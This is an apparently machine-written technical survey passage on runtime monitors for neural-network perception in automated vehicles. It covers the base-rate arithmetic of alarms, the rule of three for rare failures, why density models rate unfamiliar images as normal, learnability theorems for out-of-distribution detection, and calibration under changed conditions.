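# Estimating when learned perception fails, and whether a monitor's data can cover normal operation

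## What a perception failure monitor does and what its probabilities mean

A perception module is the component of an automated car, aircraft or train that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as the position of a runway or the presence of an obstacle on the track. It is now usually a neural network, which engineers train on many labelled examples because they cannot write rules for what a runway or an obstacle looks like. The network makes mistakes even when the camera, computer and software work as designed. A perception failure is an output wrong enough to matter for the task. A monitor is a second component that runs beside the network and accepts or rejects its output, often based on an estimated probability of failure.

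A car might have a forward camera and a network trained to draw a box around every pedestrian in each frame. If the network draws no box around a woman on a crossing, the planning software, which sets the car's path and speed, gets no signal that she is there. If it draws a box around a poster, the car may brake unnecessarily. Both are perception failures, while a box a few pixels too wide is not. A monitor has to detect these failures as the car drives. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) points out that correct labels do not exist at that time, so a monitor works from indirect signs: an odd-looking image, unusual activity inside the network, a box that flickers on and off between frames, or a disagreement with a second sensor.

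How useful an alarm is depends on how the system responds to it. The simplest response is to reject the output so that it never reaches the planner, but rejecting a pedestrian detector's doubtful box may delete a real pedestrian. The car can also fall back on another sensor or a simpler program, slow down, or alert a person. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that simple controllers that don't use learned perception are hard to design, so complex systems often default to handing control to the driver or making an emergency stop. A handover is hazardous when the driver has no time to take over, and an emergency stop can be hazardous on a motorway. A monitor therefore may need to be much more reliable to justify a full stop than to justify easing off the accelerator.

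### Typical inputs and correct outputs

Discussions of monitors often confuse three quantities. The first is how typical an input is, meaning how closely the image resembles the training data. The second is how likely the output is to be wrong, which depends on the image and on the particular network. The third is how often failures occur over a whole population of trips, which also depends on where, when and in what weather people drive. A monitor can measure one of these well and provide almost no information about the others.

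The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system has to work. Regulators in aviation and road traffic have their own wordings of this definition. For the pedestrian camera, the ODD might be "public roads in Germany, day and night, except in heavy snow". An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. It is out-of-model-scope (OMS) for a particular network if that network gives a wrong output on it, even if it resembles the training images. The term OMS comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which defines a network's scope as the set of inputs on which the network is correct. Two networks trained on the same images will therefore have different scopes. Usage has not settled, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance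 of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies almost the same phrase to inputs for which the network's internal activity lacks the features it normally relies on. Guérin and colleagues' definition has the advantage that anyone with labelled images can check whether an input meets it.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) draws these terms as overlapping sets. The largest set holds every image inside the ODD. Within it, the set of images like the training data partly overlaps the set of images on which the network is correct. Most ordinary daylight frames belong to both of these smaller sets. But the network is wrong on some familiar images, such as one where it draws no box around a pedestrian who is half hidden by a parked car in ordinary light. One image classifier that Guérin and colleagues examined misclassified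 127 of its 50,000 training images. A network can also be correct on unfamiliar images, for example when it correctly boxes the first person in a carnival costume ever to pass the camera.

A monitor that reacts only to unfamiliar images will raise an alarm for the costume but not for the hidden pedestrian. Experiments on standard image collections, and later on pictures of runways, support this. Nobody can say exactly which images count as familiar, either. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test pictures by a factor of two, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. There is a definite answer to whether the network classified each picture correctly, but not to whether the brightened pictures still belong to the training distribution.

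### What an alarm means, and what silence means

A monitor has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of perception failures it does not flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate.

Suppose the pedestrian network fails in 1% of frames, and that the monitor catches 90% of the failures (a miss rate of 10%) and raises false alarms on 5% of the good frames. Out of 100,000 frames, 1,000 are failures, of which the monitor flags 900. Of the 99,000 good frames it flags 4,950. That makes 5,850 alarms, and 900 of them, about 15%, mark a real failure. The other 94,150 frames pass in silence with 100 failures among them, or about 0.1%. In general, with failure rate p, miss rate m and false alarm rate a:

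- probability of failure given an alarm = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]
- probability of failure given silence = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The monitor catches nine failures in ten, but only fifteen per cent of its alarms are correct because good frames outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. Even if it raises false alarms on only a small share of the good frames, they outnumber the correct alarms. Makers of collision warnings for human drivers had the same problem long ago. According to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even from a sensitive device with a low false-alarm rate, and drivers dislike false warnings. At ten frames a second, the pedestrian monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, which is too often to connect it to the emergency brake.

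The 1% failure rate may not hold for customers' driving, because it is an average over the recorded trips. Suppose the network fails in 0.5% of frames by day and 5.5% by night, and 90% of the recorded frames are from daytime, which gives the 1% average. If customers do half their driving at night, the failure rate rises to 3%, although neither the network nor the monitor has changed. The table varies only the failure rate and keeps the monitor's two error rates fixed.

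| True failure rate | Alarms that mark a real failure | Silent frames that hide a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 3% | 36% | 0.32% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

As the network fails more often, an alarm is more likely to be correct, but a failure is also more likely when there is no alarm. The right-hand column matters most for safety, because the car carries on as normal when the monitor is silent. The probabilities in that column grow roughly in proportion to the failure rate. A rise in failures is also easy to overlook, because most alarms are false even before the rise. When failures go from 1% to 3% of frames, alarms go only from 5.9% to 7.6% of frames.

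It is optimistic to assume that a monitor's error rates stay fixed. Engineers measure these on recordings too, and a monitor tuned mostly on daytime failures may do badly on night-time ones. If it caught only half of the failures in the 3% case, about 1.6% of frames without an alarm would contain a failure, about fifteen times the original figure. False alarm rates also drift, at least in the related field of robot control monitors. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that one such monitor, set for 5% false alarms on validation data, produced 26.5% in use. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) stayed near its target rate in most simulated tests but reached 19% to 37% when changes in conditions compounded. If the pedestrian monitor had a 26.5% false alarm rate and failures occurred at the original 1%, only about 3% of its alarms would mark real failures.

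Many monitors output a failure probability for each frame instead of just an alarm. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so among all frames given a failure probability of 15%, about 15 in 100 should turn out to be failures. Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. A monitor that assigned 1% to every frame would be perfectly calibrated on the recordings above, but it couldn't tell one frame from another. Its probability would also be wrong both by day and by night, and the two errors would cancel out only while nine tenths of the driving took place in daylight.

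### When no failure has occurred yet

Serious failures may be so rare that the recordings contain none, but this does not show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. The rule of three therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate when there are no failures in n independent trials. If the camera has detected the pedestrian at 3,000 separate crossings at dusk without a miss, the true miss rate there could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

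Small uncertainties of this kind can reverse what an alarm means. *The First Positive* (2022) describes a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If 13,000 tests produce no false positives, a positive result looks certain to be right, but a single false positive lowers its chance of being right to 4.9%. The rule of three allows a false positive rate as high as 3 in 13,000, and at that rate the chance is below 2%.

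Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, according to RAND, a US research institute. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's result that a fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they have no higher death rate. Dividing three by the death rate per mile gives the same figure.

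Much depends on the trials being independent. A car that waits at one crossing for a minute collects 600 frames at ten frames a second, but they show the same people in the same light and amount to something closer to one trial. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how this affects the evidence. They took a network that detects cars with lidar, a laser scanner, and tested whether a rejection threshold chosen under one condition, such as clear weather, kept wrong detections within a limit under another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as a trial, but only 5 did when they counted each recorded sequence as one trial, as the dependence between frames requires. By their formula, testing even their mildest limit, 1%, takes about 370 sequences without a single false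 acceptance. The test portion of nuScenes, one of the two public driving datasets they used, had 67 sequences.

### Whether the recordings represent normal operation

Collecting more independent sequences narrows the statistical limits, but they still apply only to the conditions of the recordings. Applying them to future trips requires assuming exchangeability, which means that new and recorded cases could be swapped without changing their joint probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains it informally as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption, but frames from last summer followed by frames from next winter do not, because the seasons differ visibly, for example in what people wear. Even where the assumption holds, the resulting figures are averages. A condition too rare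 to appear in the recordings can still occur on the road, and the average doesn't show how the network will perform in that condition.

An input inside the ODD can still lie outside the training data, because an ODD names conditions in a few words and a dataset contains only particular examples of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises traffic signs for a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, whereas a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in so few training images that the network never learns it. The pedestrian camera has the same gap if its training images date from summer, since winter coats are normal and "day and night, except in heavy snow" includes them.

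*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a safety argument depends on this. Its example is a network that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany and may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. Let f be the failure rate inside the intended conditions, d the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and q the share of use outside those conditions, such as when the car has crossed into France. Because nobody can test representatively for everything outside the intended conditions, Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. The rate of unflagged failures is then at most about f(1 − d)(1 − q) + q.

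With q at 0.05% and no monitor, tests have to show that f is below 0.15%. A monitor that caught 85 of some 200 failures counts as d = 0.30 at the 99.99% confidence level Kläs and colleagues chose, which raises the limit on f to 0.21%. One wrong label per thousand test images lowers it again to 0.11%. All these figures assume that the test images are representative of German streets, which Kläs and colleagues treat as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The value of q rests partly on expert judgement. They also question whether detectors meant to recognise unfamiliar conditions in general can be credited with any detection rate, because engineers can count false alarms on normal data but have no representative sample of everything else.

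Coverage of normal operation is the extent to which the recorded data represents all conditions inside the ODD. A monitor's miss rate, false alarm rate and stated probabilities all describe the recorded data, so they contain no information about conditions that the recordings lack. Evidence of coverage would have to concern those missing conditions. Testing every condition is not feasible, and Ferreira and colleagues call validation of the complete ODD impossible for inputs as complex as camera images. Further recordings from the same roads in the same season help little.

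## Density models that rated unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones

If no dataset can cover every condition in the ODD, a monitor might still raise an alarm when the car meets a condition that the data lacks. In 1994 the machine learning researcher Christopher Bishop proposed doing this with a density model, a network that learns from the training images how common such images are in each part of the space of all possible images. The monitor rejects a new image if it falls where training images are sparse. The method is appealing partly because it needs neither labels nor examples of failures. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, tried it with modern networks. Networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles.

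### How a density becomes an alarm

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, worked mainly with normalizing flows. A flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training adjusts f until the lists that come from training images look like random draws from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of an image is then given by

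log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The term log p_z(f(x)) measures how ordinary the list is as Gaussian noise. The volume term accounts for stretching. If f spreads a small region of images over a large region of noise, the images must lie close together, so their density is higher. For example, if f(x) = 2x in one dimension, the Gaussian density at 0 is about 0.40, and stretching by 2 doubles it, so x has a density of about 0.80 at 0.

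Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, and it must be integrated over a region to give a probability. Researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density.

To build a monitor, engineers compute the densities of normal images that the model did not train on and choose a threshold that, say, 5% of them fall below. This sets the false alarm rate at 5%, but the miss rate also depends on the densities of images that nobody has collected.

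Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), then computed densities for images of house numbers (SVHN). They also trained Glow on images of clothing (FashionMNIST) and computed densities for handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Glow trained on | Bits per dimension, new images of the same kind | Bits per dimension, unfamiliar images |
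|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about 3,300 bits per image. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the density of the house-number images was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the animal and vehicle images. A monitor that rejects low-density images would accept almost all the house-number images.

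The whole distribution of house numbers had shifted towards higher densities, so the effect did not come from a few odd pictures. Flows trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, also gave higher densities to house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on. So did two other kinds of density model trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging five separately trained flows made no difference, and the gap was there throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat colour received the highest densities, at 0.589 bits per dimension, and a camera with a covered lens produces images close to these.

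### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is higher. If a model has learned a standard Gaussian, data with the same mean and half the standard deviation gets an average log density 0.375 higher than the training data. For flows whose volume term is the same for every image, they derived that house numbers should get higher densities than CIFAR-10 images whatever the network's parameters. Consistent with this, greying the images, which shrinks their spread, raised their densities. They acknowledge that the derivation is a rough approximation, and it doesn't cover flows whose volume term varies between images.

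Others point to the simplicity of the images. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that image complexity influences the density too much. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the density of clothing and digit images rose with the share of black background pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. According to *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, but little that is specific to the training images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports similar behaviour in diffusion models, a newer type of image generator. These findings are consistent with each other and describe what the models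 respond to, but they don't establish whether a model with no errors would do the same.

The typical-set explanation holds that even a model that matched the true distribution perfectly would rate the unfamiliar images as more normal. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But 100 heads will almost never happen, because its probability is only about 3 in 10 trillion. The sequences with exactly 75 heads have a combined probability of 9% because there are so many of them. Almost all the probability lies in the typical set, the sequences with roughly 75 heads. Images of house numbers might similarly have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 and still almost never occur in it. *Further Analysis of Outlier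 Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from this mismatch between typical sets and regions of high density.

The remedy is to raise an alarm when the density is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that such a test succeeds in many of the difficult cases, but that results on the same pair of datasets differ drastically between models.

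Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the fitted models instead. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws, so its true density there should be zero. They show that a small error in the model is enough to reverse the ranking. For example, a million familiar images might each have a true probability of one in a million, and 10,000 unfamiliar images a true probability of zero. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar images, each of those has a probability of 1 in a million and each familiar image has 0.99 in a million, so the model rates every unfamiliar image as more normal than every familiar one. Its average log-likelihood on familiar images falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83,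 and 99% of the images it generates would still be familiar.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Replacing one sequence with 75 heads by the sequence with 100 heads gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. If familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped, a wrong model could also detect unfamiliar images better than a perfect one. They demonstrated this by treating one trained flow as the truth. With photographs of faces as the unfamiliar images, that flow ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one in 96% of pairs, while a second, half-trained flow did so in 98%. They find this implausible for real images. The result is odd but not contradictory, so it does not refute the typical-set view.

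They assume that the two kinds of image never overlap, which they acknowledge cannot be tested. Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh reply that even the slightest random noise in the pixels makes any two collections overlap. But slight noise would give a picture of a house number only a tiny density under CIFAR-10, which cannot explain a density higher than that of a picture of a horse. Fitting errors therefore seem the more likely cause in this experiment. However, *Resultant* (2024) calls the failure unresolved, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists both explanations.

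The fitting-error explanation offers little reassurance in a safety argument, because such errors can be hard to detect. The usual check of a density model's quality is its average log-likelihood on new images of the familiar kind, and this barely changed in the example with a million images. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) adds that nobody can check whether the fit is nearly perfect, because that would require knowing the entropy of the true distribution, a measure of its spread.

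### Dividing by a background model

Ren and colleagues proposed a repair that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They assume that an image consists of a background part and a content part. If the background dominates the density, a second model that has learned only the background can cancel it out. They train this background model on copies of the training images in which they have replaced a random selection of pixels, typically 10% to 20%, with other values. This damages shapes such as sleeves but is meant to preserve general statistics. The score is

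log [p(x) / p_background(x)]

and the monitor rejects an image when the score is low.

The cancellation works if background and content are independent, both models have learned the background equally well, and the random changes mainly damage the content. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a more normal score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 when clothing was familiar and digits were unfamiliar, and from 0.095 to 0.930 when animals and vehicles were familiar and house numbers were unfamiliar.

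These improvements are large, but Ren and colleagues needed some unfamiliar data to tune the method. For the clothing experiment they used a collection of letters, which are a good stand-in for digits. Their third experiment is closer to what a car faces, because the unfamiliar cases differ less from the familiar ones, as a pedestrian in a winter coat differs from one in a summer jacket. They trained models on DNA from bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested them on bacteria discovered after 2016, tuning on those discovered in between. The ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, and it did better on new bacteria that were genetically further from the known ones.

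Serrà and colleagues' correction is also a ratio, but it uses an estimate of image complexity instead of the background model. In both cases, the denominator is in effect a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Zhang and colleagues point out that a likelihood ratio is the best possible test when this guess is right, but that it is less able to detect other unfamiliar inputs as a result.

### A perfect density depends on the scale

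Even a density model with no fitting error would not settle which inputs are anomalies, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Their reason is that densities change when the same information is written on a different scale. If z = f(x) for an invertible f, then in one dimension

p_z(z) = p_x(x) / |f′(x)|

If a sensor measures brightness x between 0 and 1, and the true density is p_x(x) = 2(1 − x), dark readings are more common than bright ones. Storing the square root of each reading, z = √x, loses no information, because squaring z gives x back. Image files often store brightness in a similarly compressed form. The derivative of √x is 1/(2√x), so the density of z is p_x(x) × 2√x.

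| Brightness x | Density of x | Stored value z | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.396 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.553 |

A monitor that rejects densities below 0.4 accepts the dark reading and rejects the bright one when it computes density over x, and does the reverse when it computes density over z. Both monitors use the exact true distribution and have low false alarm rates, about 4% and 3%. Their results differ only because x and z put the readings on different scales.

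Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive everywhere and the input space has no holes or dents, a suitable change of scale can give every point almost any density. One such change makes the density the same everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish between points. In two or more dimensions, a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without altering the overall distribution. This also limits methods that look for anomalies in a flow's noise. *The Signal in the Noise* proposes checking whether an image maps to typical Gaussian noise, but a flow can match the Gaussian perfectly and still map an anomaly to a typical point.

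Their proofs use specially built transformations, whereas engineers choose a pixel format for reasons unrelated to monitoring, such as file size or how the picture looks to people. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an input with zero density keeps zero density on every scale, so it stays below every normal input. The argument therefore applies only to rare conditions that belong to the true distribution, which are the conditions inside an ODD that a dataset is likely to miss.

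A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because both change by the same factor. If the background density in the example is 1 for every x, it becomes 2√x for z. The dark reading's ratio is then 1.98/1 on the x scale and 0.396/0.2 on the z scale, and both equal 1.98. Someone has to choose the background density, but Le Lan and Dinh consider an explicit choice better than one implicit in the pixel format.

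### What the learnability theorems rule out

All these methods rely on assumptions about the unfamiliar images, and theorems show that some such assumption is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score computed from a single input, there are unfamiliar distributions on which it does no better than chance, even if it uses the true distribution of familiar inputs. For example, moving each point from a round two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line, without changing its distance from the centre, turns the cloud of points into a line. Each point's density under the original Gaussian stays the same, so a density score cannot detect the change.

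In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether more data could help, and they extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some algorithm trained only on familiar examples approaches the best achievable error rate as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, because nobody knows in advance which pair the system will encounter.

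Detection cannot be learned if every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is possible, because some inputs could belong to either one. An image of fog, for example, might come from inside or outside the ODD. The best rule accepts that image if unfamiliar inputs are rare in operation and rejects it if they are common. The training data contains no information about how common they are, so no amount of it can show which rule is better.

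Even without overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable, under mild conditions, when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the algorithm chooses from rules of limited complexity, as a neural network of fixed size does. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and the data don't determine whether a gap contains unfamiliar images or normal ones missing from the training set. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result to rules of any complexity.

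Fang and colleagues also prove that learning is possible if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the class of rules includes nearly every conceivable one. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but a CIFAR-10 image can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms, so this result is little practical help. Learning is also possible when the number of candidate distributions of familiar data is finite and, for each of them, a single rule works nearly as well as possible against every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. The researchers interpret their results as supporting detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

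Garov and Chaudhuri give conditions that are easier to picture. Detection is learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or if the two don't overlap and one of the distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. However, engineers can know in advance how much data is enough only if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size. A safety argument requires a known amount, because engineers have to decide at some point that they have recorded enough.

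Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because benchmarks have convenient properties. For example, there is a wide gap between images of clothing and images of digits. Conditions inside an ODD often change gradually, as when dusk turns into night or light rain into heavy rain, so a guarantee that depends on a gap provides little assurance about those missing from the data.

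### Large pretrained encoders as the model of normality

Many recent detectors examine the features (the numbers in the last internal layer) or the confidence of a network trained to classify images, rather than estimating a density over pixels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this cannot work reliably because neither measure shows whether an image comes from a different distribution. Distances between features show whether an image's features are unusual, and low confidence means that the network does not clearly favor one of its known classes.

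A small network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and a standard distance measure had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Networks trained on ImageNet often gave low confidence scores to ordinary ImageNet pictures with several objects in them, and high scores to unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks, confidence thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

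Li and colleagues extend the criticism to density models. Detection depends on comparing the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but a density model estimates only the first, so a better fit can make detection worse. In their simplest example, familiar and unfamiliar values follow Gaussians with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A correct model of the familiar values gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places their mean far below 0 gives about 0.92, because it assigns lower density to larger values, and the unfamiliar values happen to be larger.

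An encoder is a network that turns an image into features that other programs can use. One trained on far more images than a small classifier may have learned features that the classifier lacks. Engineers can run their own normal images through the encoder and measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the normal images. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve networks, including the largest version of DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on images from the internet. They used ImageNet for the familiar images and ImageNet-OOD, a collection of similar kinds of pictures of classes that ImageNet does not contain, for the unfamiliar ones.

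Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best result that any detector could get from the features. A real monitor could never be trained this way. Even with DINOv2 features, the classifier ranked a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because their classifier could draw only a linear boundary and a more flexible one might do better. Detectors trained only on familiar images did clearly worse than this classifier.

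Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks and more pretraining data helped, but progress on these similar-looking images was very slow. Much of the remaining gap came from features unrelated to the difference between the two collections. The distance measure improved considerably when Li and colleagues selected the useful features by looking at the unfamiliar images. In a smaller network, however, the features that worked best for one unfamiliar collection did worse on others.

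Pretraining therefore reduces the problem but leaves part of it to engineers. A large encoder provides a much better scale for comparing images than pixel values do, but engineers still have to decide which differences matter, without examples of what they want to detect. They would face the same decision with an encoder trained on images and captions together.

Some differences should not set off an alarm. Hodge and colleagues describe a network trained on daytime images and then used at night, when objects look different but their correct labels stay the same. It is usually better for a perception module to handle such a change than for a monitor to reject every image taken after dark. However, handling altered images can conflict with detecting unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues trained a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images, it got better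 at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

Adding an explicit class for "anything else" addresses the problem more directly, but it needs examples that resemble the unfamiliar images the system will encounter. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines. They say it is unrealistic to expect suitable examples in applications such as autonomous driving, because the unfamiliar situations are different each time.

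## Warning systems with a statistical limit on missed failures

Density models can be built without examples of failure, but engineers cannot use them to calculate a miss rate. Engineers who have recorded failures, even a few dozen, can use them to set an alarm threshold with a statistical limit on the share of failures it misses. This requires a score that ranks situations by how likely a failure is. The easiest score to obtain is the perception network's own confidence score.

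### Confidence scores under changed conditions

A network that classifies images computes a number zᵢ for each class i. The softmax function turns these numbers into values that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the classes pedestrian, cyclist and background have the numbers 4, 1 and 0, the formula gives pedestrian a value of 0.94. The formula doesn't ensure that 94 out of 100 predictions with this value are correct, even though it looks like a probability. Training pushes the value for the right class towards 1 on the training images, and can keep doing so after the network classifies them all correctly. Researchers showed in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026).

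A further problem with object detectors is that they score only the boxes they draw, so a pedestrian without a box has no score. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector whose errors on unfamiliar driving data were mostly missed objects.

The usual correction is temperature scaling. Engineers choose a constant T and divide every zᵢ by it, so that the resulting probabilities fit labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, the pedestrian's value drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The ranking of the classes stays the same. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) points out that the method cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the original scores don't.

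To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. A group with 90% average confidence and 80% correct predictions has a gap of 10 percentage points. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared on a large scale how reliable such measures remain when the data changes. Corrections like temperature scaling were inadequate, while ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, did better. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, measured the same effect on street scenes, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They fitted the temperature on clean images, then added noise, blur,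 brightness changes, compression or artificial fog to the test images.

| Calibration error | Clean images | Mild corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| Ensemble of five with temperature scaling | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.062 |

The corrected ensemble remained the best of the three, but its error under strong corruption was almost six times its error on clean images. At that level of corruption, it was about as badly calibrated as a single uncorrected network on clean images.

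The size of the effect varies between networks. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the error of the DETR detector rose from 0.438 in clear weather to 0.579 at night, while YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated throughout. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a temperature correction fitted on clear satellite images barely changed the error under cloud, which was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it.

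Pretraining on large image collections seems to help. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) found errors above 16% under corruption for ensembles trained from scratch and only 1% to 2% for ensembles built on a pretrained network, although the two figures come from different datasets. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks and tested them on real changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region. Ensembles of pretrained networks performed best. Adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images helped single networks. But improving calibration under changed conditions often made it worse under the original ones, so engineers would need to know how often each will occur.

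Engineers can also train a second network to predict the failures of the first. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, describe several such predictors, including one that uses camera images to predict when a drone's obstacle detector will fail. These earlier predictors needed labelled failures collected before deployment. Rabiee and Biswas's own robots label their data as they drive, by checking whether readings agree across sensors and over time. A failure predictor can learn that glare or blank walls cause errors even when the perception network is confident, but it outputs only a score, with no statistical limit on how many failures it misses.

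### From recorded failures to an alarm threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn any score, even one from a badly calibrated network, into a decision with a known error rate. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses it to set the thresholds of warning systems. The paper's method needs recorded failures that are exchangeable with the next failure.

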